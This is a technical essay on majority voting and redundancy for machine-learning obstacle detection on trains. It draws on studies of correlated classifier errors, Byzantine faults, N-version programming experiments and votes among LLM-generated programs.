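Some voters output a label even when the vote is tied. *Efficient Majority Voting in Digital Hardware* (Baumgartner, Huemer and Lunglmayr, 2021) presents a circuit for votes among many decision trees. The circuit counts the votes for each class and breaks a tie by choosing the highest-numbered of the tied classes. If "clear" were numbered last, it would output "clear" for the three answers above.

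In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif describe a similar rule hidden inside a digit classifier, whose output software picks the earlier digit when two tie for the top score. They also counted ties in three versions of another network, using 10,000 test images. Each version produced between three and eight ties after training on 1,000 images, and none after training on 60,000. Rare ties are easy to overlook in testing, so the designer should write the rule down. On a train, any tie that includes an obstacle should count as "blocked".

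Each decision also needs the number of the picture it refers to. Otherwise, the voter could compare unit A's answer for the current picture with unit B's answer for the previous one. The voter's deadline for receiving decisions has to be short, because a train at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second. After the deadline, the voter should not count a missing decision as a vote for "clear". Under 2oo3, the train can still move if the other two units both report "clear".

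Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, describe a voter's rules as modules drop out. With three working modules, two must agree. With two, both must agree, or the voter skips its output and waits for the next input. With one, the voter accepts that module's output. They note that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row. At 25 pictures per second, a limit of ten would allow 0.4 seconds without an output, or 11 metres of travel at the speed above. The single-module rule is hard to justify on a train, which could stop instead of continuing without any comparison just after two modules have failed.

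### Two networks reading the same digit

Doran and Reif measured how often a two-out-of-two (2oo2) voter is left undecided. They used two kinds of network to read handwritten digits, one fully connected and one convolutional. Both calculate with one- or two-bit numbers, which suits them to small configurable chips. The voter gave a result only when the two networks' outputs matched. The networks were trained on 60,000 images, and the table shows results on 10,000 others.

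| Pair of networks | Correct output | Wrong output | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Two fully connected, different precision | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional, different precision | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% |

The fully connected network in the first row misclassified 1.60 percent of the digits on its own, and the convolutional network misclassified 0.42 percent. Requiring the two to agree cut the rate of wrong outputs to less than half that of the better network. The two fully connected networks differed only in numerical precision, and requiring them to agree removed only about a quarter of the better one's errors.

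Doran and Reif nevertheless thought the result unfavourable for safety use. They had expected one network to recognise every digit the other did and more, so the pair would be right as often as the weaker network. Instead, each network read some digits that the other misread, so the pair was right less often than either network alone. They concluded that a designer would have to treat the system as fully probabilistic or question what counts as the true answer, and they considered neither option good for functional safety.

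The outcome they had expected would have been worse for safety, though. If the better network recognised every digit the weaker one did, the weaker one would also misread every digit the better one did. Comparing their answers would then catch the better network's errors only when the two chose different wrong digits. The remaining 0.19 percent is a better reason for concern. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on about 0.007 percent of the digits. The published rates imply that both were wrong on 0.25 percent, and that they chose the same wrong digit in three quarters of those cases.

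Doran and Reif also tried adding the scores of two convolutional networks instead of comparing their labels. For one pair, this raised correct outputs from 99.33 to 99.63 percent. It also raised wrong outputs from 0.21 to 0.37 percent, because a sum of scores always produces an answer.

### When the answers are boxes

A voter can compare two digits directly, but two detectors almost never draw exactly the same box around a tree, so the voter must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. In Nagao and Machida's method, the voter groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough, measured by the same ratio of shared to total area as before. Their three rules then keep a group if it contains boxes from any version (affirmative acceptance), at least half of the versions (consensus) or all of them (unanimous acceptance). When the number of versions is even, consensus can accept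 a group with exactly half of them, which is less than a majority. With two versions, consensus therefore keeps every box, as affirmative acceptance does.

The overlap threshold affects distant objects most. Suppose two detectors find the same person, but one draws the box 2 pixels further right. If the person is nearby and 100 pixels wide, the overlap is 98/102, or 0.96. If the person is far away and 10 pixels wide, it is 8/12, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the voter accepts both matches, but with a threshold of 0.8, it counts the distant person as a disagreement. A strict threshold is therefore a particular problem for trains, which need to detect obstacles early, while they still look small.

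Accepting a box is a vote for "blocked", so requiring more versions to agree makes the voter less cautious, the reverse of the usual case. Under unanimous acceptance, a single version that misses the tree removes it from the output, which is a 1oo3 rule for "clear" in the terms of the first table. Under affirmative acceptance, the train can proceed only if every version finds nothing.

In Nagao and Machida's simulated street scenes, unanimous acceptance also scored worst on mean average precision. With five different detectors on one camera, it reached 0.410, against 0.559 for consensus and 0.563 for affirmative acceptance. One detector on five cameras scored between 0.308 and 0.387 under the three rules, against 0.522 for the centre camera alone. Nagao and Machida explain that objects appear shifted or partly hidden in the outer cameras, and they scored every box against the centre camera's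 view. A voter that combines cameras should therefore convert the boxes to positions on the ground before it matches them.

They suggest affirmative or consensus acceptance when coverage is high, and unanimous acceptance when certainty is high. This advice is based on how these measures correlated with average precision, which penalises false boxes as well as misses. A train's designer should choose based on the harm a missed obstacle could cause, which favours affirmative acceptance even if average precision falls.

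#### One detector, several altered pictures

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, builds double and triple redundancy from a single detector. Safety computers usually compare the outputs of redundant copies bit for bit and treat any mismatch as a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes comparing the meaning of the outputs instead, so two results can both be acceptable even if their confidence values differ. This allows the copies to receive slightly different images.

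The project's software, *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs two or three copies of the YOLOv4 detector. It offers 17 ways to alter a picture, including mirroring, blurring, added noise and changes in brightness. Many of the default changes are small, such as a shift of 5 pixels or a rotation of 0.8 degrees. The software reverses changes of position before it merges the results, so that the boxes line up. It also combines cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one "vehicle" class, so a disagreement over the type of vehicle doesn't count.

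The developers evaluated the scheme on two public image collections, COCO and KITTI, and claim that it tolerates both random hardware faults and inaccuracies of the model. Their fault-injection tool corrupts one random operation in a random layer, either in one copy or in every copy at once. The second option matters because the published version runs all the copies on one graphics processor. If the copies all received the same picture, the same fault could produce the same wrong result in each, and the voter would detect nothing. Altering the pictures makes the fault act on different numbers in each copy, so the wrong results are more likely to differ.

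The software can merge the copies' outputs by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. If a fault cuts one copy's confidence in a real person from 0.7 to 0 while the other two stay at 0.7, the average falls to 0.47, below the default threshold of 0.5, and the software drops the detection. Voting or taking the maximum would keep it. But taking the maximum would also keep a false object that a fault had created in one copy.

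An earlier test shows why altered pictures can correct some of a model's errors. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit eight that their convolutional network had misread and rotated each through a full circle, one degree at a time. The network recognised every image at some angles, and ten of the 11 at about 340 degrees. But they chose those images because they already knew the answers were wrong, whereas a voter on a train has no way to determine which version of a picture gives the right answer.

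### Damaged models in a driving simulator

Voting on boxes has also been part of a complete driving loop. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) had a simulated car follow another vehicle along a single lane in CARLA, the driving simulator that Nagao and Machida later used. The car's perception system ran one, two or three YOLOv5 detectors, in small, medium and large versions. The researchers damaged some detectors for the whole run by putting a random value between −100 and 300 into the weights of a random layer.

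Two detectors agreed if their labels matched and their boxes overlapped by more than 0.8. With two or three working detectors, the voter needed two that agreed. If it found no such pair, it gave no output, and the car did not update its speed or acceleration. The car drove the route ten times with each combination of detectors.

| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision | Share of frames in collision |
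|---|---|---|---|
| One, two or three undamaged | 0 of 50 | none | 0% |
| One damaged | 27 of 30 | 89 to 119 | 71 to 77% |
| One undamaged, one damaged | 13 of 20 | 64 to 66 | 55 to 63% |
| Two damaged | 9 of 10 | 64 | 81% |
| Two undamaged, one damaged | 0 of 20 | none | 0% |
| One undamaged, two damaged | 12 of 20 | 272 to 335 | 29 to 33% |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 | 187 | 57% |

The system with three detectors had no collisions in 20 runs with one detector damaged. This is weak evidence, because a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent is compatible with that result at the 95 percent confidence level.

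The results for pairs show that an undecided output can be dangerous. A car with one damaged detector in a pair crashed less often than a car with only a damaged detector, but its first collisions came earlier. The car began the run already moving and close to the vehicle ahead. When the detectors disagreed about that vehicle, the voter gave no output and the car kept its speed. A 2oo2 rule that braked on disagreement would have slowed the car in those cases.

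Wen and colleagues used one short route, on which the undamaged detectors never caused a crash. Their study therefore tested protection against damage rather than against errors that undamaged models share. It also used only one level of voting, with no vote inside each unit.

The same group's 2025 paper makes the opposite assumption and counts a skipped output as no error. It models traffic-sign classifiers that can become damaged or stop working. When one module was restarted every 300 seconds to clear hidden damage, the two-version system had a reliability of 0.967 and the three-version system 0.953. Wen and colleagues say the two-version system's advantage would disappear if skipping were unsafe.

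The published reliability values also contain a mistake. With all modules undamaged, they are 0.989 for three versions and 0.977 for two. Under the model's assumptions, three versions cannot be more reliable than two, because any picture that two modules both get wrong also makes a three-module vote fail. The mistake comes from a misplaced bracket, and the formula stated earlier in the paper gives 0.947 for three versions. Correcting the mistake would widen the two-version system's lead.

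### Faults in the voter

If the voter's output is stuck at "clear", the nine classifiers no longer affect the train. The simplest protection is to keep the voter small. For three units and two labels, a 2oo3 voter needs one AND gate for each pair of units and an OR gate to combine the results. It has only eight possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all. A voter that matches boxes needs thresholds and tie rules, and nobody can test every possible set of boxes. This is a good reason to match boxes inside each unit and send the final voter only "clear" or "blocked".

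Wen and colleagues assume that the voter never fails, reasoning that it is simple enough to build entirely in hardware or to put inside formally verified system software. This argument is more convincing for a voter made of a few logic gates than for one that does box matching, as in their driving study. Even small circuits can fail, and voting circuits caused some of the wrong results that remained when the Safe-NEureka chip ran in redundancy mode.

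Designers can also replicate the voter. According to Flammini and colleagues, most real railway computers distribute the voting among the units in software. Suppose two voters each control one of two switches wired in series, and the brakes apply when the current stops. Either voter can then stop the train, even if the other is stuck at "clear". This is a 2oo2 rule for voters, with the same drawback of more needless stops.

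The device that shuts down a disagreeing unit can fail too. In Flammini and colleagues' model of a 2oo2 computer, each unit produces an incorrect output with a probability of about 2.19 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and two incorrect outputs match one time in ten. The chance of two matching incorrect outputs in the same hour is

(2.19 × 10⁻⁶)² × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁻¹³.

The shutdown device has a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so one incorrect unit combined with a failed device adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the device's failure probability were one in a million, that combination would be about nine times as likely as two matching incorrect outputs. The model leaves out failures with a common cause, so its very low total does not account for classifiers that make the same mistake.

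A fault in the comparison logic can stay hidden for a long time, because a broken comparator still gives the right output when the units agree, and they agree on nearly every picture. A self-test can reveal this kind of fault, called a latent fault, by feeding the voter decisions that deliberately disagree. If the comparator breaks about once in a million hours, the average chance that it is broken at any given moment is about 0.44 percent with one test a year and about 0.0012 percent with a daily test. The train should be standing still with its brakes applied during the test, so that a simulated "clear" cannot release it.

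The chips in the units also need such tests. Saxena's slides on object detection in cars list tests when the driver switches the car on or off and periodic tests during the journey, because error-correcting codes and parity checks miss some permanent faults.

### A unit that sends different votes to different voters

Replicated voters can disagree even when they all work. Suppose a tree lies across the rails. Unit A reports "blocked", but unit B misses the tree and reports "clear". Unit C's weak output signal lies halfway between the voltages for the two decisions. One voter reads it as "blocked" and the other as "clear", so each voter finds two matching decisions, but the voters give opposite outputs. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, meaning that a faulty part can behave in any way, including sending different values to different receivers.

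Because the voters' switches are in series, the train brakes, which is a safe state. An aircraft's control computers have no equivalent, so they must first agree on what C sent. Exchanging the values they received is not enough with only three participants. If B received "clear" from C and A reports that C sent "blocked", B cannot tell whether C sent two different values or A is passing on a false one.

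A fourth participant, D, solves the problem. C sends its value to A, B and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of the three values. If C is faulty, A, B and D all work correctly and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result. If A is faulty instead, B and D each hold two copies of C's true value, which form a majority over A's false report.

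In general, tolerating f such faults takes 3f + 1 participants when several of them must reach the same decision and cannot prove what the others sent, or when messages can arrive arbitrarily late. A single trusted voter needs only 2f + 1 units, because there is no second voter to which a faulty unit could send a different value. Three units are therefore enough for the train to tolerate one fault if its single voter is trustworthy. If replicated voters require a fourth participant, it could be a small computer that relays messages and runs no classifiers.

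deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using agreement protocols of this kind among several different AI models. In the protocol they describe in most detail, one module proposes an output, and the modules exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that at least 2f + 1 of them accept the same proposal. With four modules and one possible fault, three must accept. Any two groups of three out of four have at least two members in common, at most one of them faulty, so two different outputs cannot both pass. In another of their examples there are five modules, and they suggest that three or four should agree. Three would be too few, because two groups of three out of five may share only the faulty module.

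The proposal reports no experiments, so it gives no error rates or response times for AI models. deVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle as a working precedent. The Shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup. That precedent supports redundancy among flight computers, but it doesn't show that several trained models would avoid making the same misjudgement.

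An agreement protocol ensures that the working modules adopt the same output, but that output may still be wrong. Such protocols tend to treat a dissenting module as faulty, even if it has recognised something that the others missed. In one example from the paper, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. The object is a bag, but the car would also drive on after the same votes if the object were a person. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest restarting or replacing modules that often deviate from the consensus, which could remove the classifier that is best at recognising unusual obstacles.

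They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f modules at once, so they recommend different designs and training data. With four modules, f is 1, so the guarantee fails if two models miss the same snow-covered tree.

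## Calculating the chance of an unsafe output

Every voting rule fails if enough versions miss the same obstacle, so the chance of an unsafe output depends on how often this happens. Assuming that errors are independent makes the calculation short, but experiments with classifiers and with ordinary programs have found far more joint errors than that assumption predicts.

### The majority formula

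Suppose the track is blocked and three versions miss the obstacle with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If their errors are independent, versions 1 and 2 are wrong while version 3 is right with probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃). The other two pairs work the same way, and all three versions are wrong with probability p₁p₂p₃. Adding the four cases gives

chance of a wrong majority = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

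If three versions err independently, each with probability p, the probability that at least two of them err is 3p² − 2p³, which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half.

A majority vote among versions of unequal quality can be wrong more often than the best version alone, even if their errors are independent. If one version is wrong 0.5 percent of the time and the other two are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 1.09 percent of the time, mainly because the two weak versions are sometimes wrong together and outvote the good one.

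The train's layout uses the formula twice. Suppose each classifier misses the obstacle in 1 percent of pictures. A unit of three classifiers then misses it with probability

u = 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ = 0.000298.

A hardware fault can also make the unit report "clear". If that has a probability of 0.0001, the unit is wrong with probability

w = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000298 = 0.000398,

and the final two-out-of-three vote is wrong with probability

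3w² − 2w³ = 0.00000048.

That is about one miss in two million pictures of a blocked track, from classifiers that each miss one in a hundred.

### Five assumptions behind the result

| Assumption | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| Hardware faults affect the units independently | One voltage dip disturbs several units |
| On each input, one model's error does not change the chance of another's | The models find the same pictures hard |
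| Hardware faults are unrelated to how hard the picture is | A fault changes a label most easily when the scores are already close |
| The voter works | Its output sticks at "clear" |
| The test inputs resemble those in operation | The line has more snow than the test set |

Small departures from these assumptions can add more risk than the calculated figure. If shared causes account for 2 percent of the units' hardware failures, the chance of an unsafe output rises by 0.000002 under the beta-factor model, about four times the calculated figure. A one-in-a-million chance that the voter is stuck at "clear" adds about twice the calculated figure.

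A less obvious link is the one between hardware faults and difficult pictures. Suppose that wrong labels from hardware faults and from the models both occur only on the same 5 percent of pictures. Each kind of error is then 20 times as frequent on those pictures as it is on average, so the two coincide at 20 times the product of their average rates.

The test inputs matter because, with systematic faults, chance comes mostly from which inputs arrive. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives this as the reason for applying probability to such faults at all. An error rate therefore applies to a product only in a particular environment. If a classifier errs on 40 percent of snowy pictures and 0.1 percent of others, its overall error rate is 2.1 percent on a line where 5 percent of pictures are snowy, and 8.1 percent where 20 percent are.

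The calculation should also treat the train's complete approach to one tree as a single input, just as Littlewood and colleagues treat a whole sequence of sensor readings as one input to a nuclear reactor's protection system. A classifier that misses a snow-covered tree in one picture will probably miss it again a twenty-fifth of a second later, so multiplying the error rates of successive pictures would again wrongly assume independence.

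Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent in systems that need very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### Three digit classifiers, counted error by error

At ordinary error rates, a developer can count the joint errors. Machida did this in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes the 980 zeros his group used. He trained a convolutional neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine on the same 60,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others.

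| Models that were wrong | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 109 |
| Random forest | 293 |
| Support vector machine | 296 |
| Network and forest | 82 |
| Network and support vector machine | 73 |
| Forest and support vector machine | 170 |
| All three | 66 |

The rows overlap. For example, the 82 images that the network and the forest both got wrong include the 66 that defeated all three models. Adding the three pairs therefore counts those 66 images three times, and two of the three must come off again:

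82 + 73 + 170 − 2 × 66 = 193.

At least two models were wrong on 193 images, while the formula for independent errors predicts about 15. The neural network alone was wrong on 109, so the majority vote did worse than its best member.

Voting corrects the network's error only when both other models are right, which happened on 20 images. It introduces an error when the network is right and both others are wrong, which happened on 104. Voting therefore made 84 more errors than the network alone, 193 instead of 109. Machida generalizes this, stating that voting beats the best model only if that model errs alone more often than the other two err together without it.

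The majority vote is wrong on at most these 193 images. With ten possible digits, two wrong models may choose different ones, and then there may be no majority. A system that stops when there is no majority could produce fewer than 193 unsafe outputs, but Machida does not report how often the vote had no majority.

The overlap values in Machida's table can't be used directly in his formula. The formula defines an overlap as a share of all test images, so the overlap of the network and the forest is 82/10,000, or 0.0082. The table instead divides by the size of the smaller error set, which gives 82/109, or 0.7523. Putting the table's values into the formula would give the vote a reliability of 21 percent instead of the correct 98.07 percent.

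His published coverage and certainty figures are enough to make the same count for three neural networks of different architectures and for 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs.

| Test and models | Best model wrong | At least two wrong | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three kinds of model | 109 | 193 | 15 |
| Digits, three neural networks | 89 | 90 | 4 |
| Signs, three kinds of model | 130 | 230 | 73 |
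| Signs, three neural networks | 130 | 149 | 35 |

The vote never beat the best model, although it came within one image of it with the three networks on digits. Machida still thinks voting can be useful when developers do not know which model will be best, for instance in a new environment.

He recommends diverse models mainly for detecting errors, and the digit results support this. Requiring all three kinds of model to agree would have produced at most 66 wrong labels, compared with the network's 109, but would have withheld a label on at least 373 images. This trade-off suits a train that can brake, provided that later pictures resolve most of the disagreements.

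### What a correlation does to the estimate

If two versions have the same error probability p, rearranging the formula for the correlation ρ gives

joint error = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.6, about the value that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for their most diverse pairs. The probability that both versions are wrong is then about 0.00006. Assuming independence would give 0.00000001, which is 6,000 times too low. A train that needs both versions to report "clear" would make only 40 percent fewer unsafe errors than a train with one version.

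Improving the versions enough to halve p would quarter their joint error if they were independent, but here only halves it, because nearly all of the joint error is proportional to p. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as the versions improve, and a developer would have to measure whether it does.

For three versions, the correlation between pairs is not enough to calculate the majority's error rate. Suppose each version makes 100 errors in a million inputs and every pair shares 60 of them, so the correlation is fixed. If all three versions fail on the same 60 inputs, the majority is wrong 60 times. But all three could share only 20 errors, with each pair sharing another 40. The majority is then wrong 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 times, more often than a single version.

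An older formula that applies one overlap figure to every pair predicted 262 errors for Machida's three kinds of digit classifier, but he counted only 193. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already doubted that one coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance that versions fail together probably varies from input to input. They built their model on that variation.

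### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Different developers might produce different versions from one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all these possible versions that get x wrong. Eckhardt and Lee call this share the intensity of coincident errors, and later papers call it difficulty.

Now choose two versions at random from this population. On any particular input, the choices are independent, so both versions are wrong with probability θ(x)². The chance that both are wrong on an input from actual use is the average of this over all inputs:

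average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If versions failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be the square of the average. The actual chance exceeds this by the variance, which is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, even developers who never speak to one another will therefore produce versions that fail together more often than independent versions would. If one classifier misses an obstacle, the picture was probably a hard one, so the next classifier is more likely to miss it too.

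For a majority of three, the expected error rate is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³. Eckhardt and Lee count an error whenever most versions are wrong, even if their wrong outputs differ, because they had in mind critical systems with no safe state.

#### A worked example

Suppose that 95 percent of pictures are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and 5 percent are hard, with an error rate of 40 percent. One classifier is wrong on 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 2.1 percent, of all pictures.

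| Layout | Error rate if errors were independent | Error rate with shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Majority of three | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| Nine classifiers in the two-level vote | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

A single classifier makes few errors on the easy pictures, and voting removes nearly all of them. On the hard pictures, one classifier is wrong 40 percent of the time, a unit of three 35 percent and the two-level vote 28 percent. The last row is a calculation for the full layout, not a measurement. It assumes that the hardware works perfectly, yet the error rate is still almost 3,000 times what independence predicts. The correlation between two of these classifiers is 0.37, which is lower than for most of the pairs that Gottschalk and colleagues measured, so the example isn't extreme.

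If the error rate on hard pictures rises from 40 to 60 percent, voting makes the system worse. Each classifier is then more likely to be wrong than right on a hard picture, so adding votes makes a wrong result more likely. One classifier is wrong on 3.1 percent of all pictures, a majority of three on 3.2 percent and the two-level vote on 3.6 percent.

Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether the best number of versions could be something other than one or infinity, and it can. Suppose that 5 percent of pictures have an error rate of 30 percent, another 5 percent have an error rate of 55 percent, and no version misclassifies the rest. One version is wrong on 4.25 percent of all pictures, and a flat majority of nine is wrong on 3.6 percent. As more versions are added, the rate eventually rises towards 5 percent, because a very large majority gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all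 of the second group wrong.

#### Estimating difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee noted that little evidence was available for estimating θ. Estimating it for ordinary software would mean paying many teams to write the same program. It costs less for classifiers, because a developer can train dozens automatically and record how many misclassify each picture. However, the estimate applies only to models produced by that training method, and a picture that every model misclassifies may be mislabeled.

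Difficulty also changes during development. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to versions that improve through debugging, and examines the trade-off between more reliable versions and a possible loss of diversity. If engineers retrain all nine of the train's classifiers on the same collection of missed pictures, each classifier should improve. But the remaining errors of all nine will increasingly be on the same scenes, those the collection doesn't include.

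### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method now has its own difficulty function. If version A comes from one method and version B from another, then

joint error = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

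The covariance is positive if both methods tend to do poorly on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose that method A has a 40 percent error rate on 5 percent of pictures, and method B has the same error rate on a different 5 percent. Each method has a 0.1 percent error rate on the rest of the pictures. Either method alone still has an overall error rate of 2.1 percent.

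| Hard pictures | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|
| The same for both methods | 0.80% |
| Unrelated, as under independence | 0.044% |
| Entirely different | 0.004% |

This is the theoretical case for forcing versions to differ instead of hoping that separate teams will produce different ones by chance. In practice, it is difficult to find two methods that tend to fail on different inputs. Machida's support vector machine and neural network work very differently, but they shared 73 errors on digits, when three would be expected if their errors were independent.

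### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Earlier researchers had built several versions of a program without properly testing whether the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to separately write the same program, which had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

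Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, so that the acceptance procedure would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million such events would occur in about twenty years of operation.

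Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

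The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which they could do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. The fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. Knight and Leveson attribute the fault to a poor understanding of geometry rather than an unclear specification.

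#### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, repeatedly criticised the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. He and Lyu pointed to a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure joint failures, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures,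 which left the programmers less room to differ.

A NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, provided better evidence. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to UCLA's, Kelly took part, and the programs' failures were also not independent.

The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the programmers had done their own testing beforehand, and that the low failure rates showed this testing was good. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

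Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong. He would have counted only matching wrong outputs. They replied that a system which produces no output when it should has also failed. That is true for an aircraft, but Joseph's objection is reasonable for a train with a safe state, because failures that lead to a controlled stop are not unsafe errors.

The use of students and small programs is a limitation, and Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the rival experiments shared it. They doubt that professionals would do better, since one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none. They also stress that they showed only that independence did not hold for one problem, and they advise against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems whose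 safety analysis assumes independence.

### Can dependent versions still be worth having?

Rejecting independence does not mean that voting is useless. Knight and Leveson's reply lists failure rates for single programs and for votes among three.

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | One program | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
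| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs failed about 17 times less often than an average program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, but even a 17-fold improvement may be hard to achieve by improving one program. Voting helped far less in Kelly's experiment, where the programs failed very often, though he may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

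Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, used the Knight and Leveson data to compare a group of versions with the single version that developers could build instead. He considers this the right comparison, rather than one with an ideal group whose versions fail independently. In the abstract, titled *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, he concludes that diverse channels are significantly better than even state-of-the-art single versions, and that they are cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

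The argument depends on averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accept that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average" (their quotation marks). A particular group of programs may be much less reliable than the average group. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no vote could have been more reliable than the six programs that never failed.

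The developers could not have identified those six in advance, though. A program with the average failure rate of 0.0007 has an 87 percent chance of passing 200 tests. Nearly all the programs would therefore have looked equally good, and voting protects against choosing a bad one by accident.

This benefit is smaller for many classifiers, because they make enough errors for a test to show which model is best. On Machida's 10,000 digits, a network made 109 errors and a forest made 293, so the network was clearly better. A developer who has such a test should compare the vote with the best model, not the average one. Hatton's argument is stronger when the models' error rates are too low to tell apart, or when operating conditions may change which model is best.

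### How much of the promised gain voting delivers

Extra versions of a program used to be expensive because each needed its own team of programmers. Language models have made them much cheaper, so people have begun experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether versions written by language models fail independently.

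They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the rest. A vote counted as reliable on a problem only if most of its programs passed each test for that problem. To measure the benefit, the researchers defined

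redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

A value of 1 means voting achieves all the gain it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means it achieves none. The value is negative if the vote is less reliable than its average member. Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual gains and the possible gains over many groups before dividing, to avoid denominators close to zero.

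| Programs in the vote | Reliability | Effectiveness, all groups | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. An effectiveness of 0.44 for five programs implies that reliability would have risen to about 0.95, instead of 0.91, if their failures had been independent. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

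A voting group can have low effectiveness but high reliability. Groups of programs from one model had the lowest effectiveness but a higher reliability, 0.92 with three programs and 0.94 with five. Nogueira and colleagues explain that strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they made up more of the single-model groups. Those groups were reliable more because their individual programs were good than because voting helped.

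The choice of models made a large difference. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Groups drawn from one pair of weak models had a negative effectiveness with five programs. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

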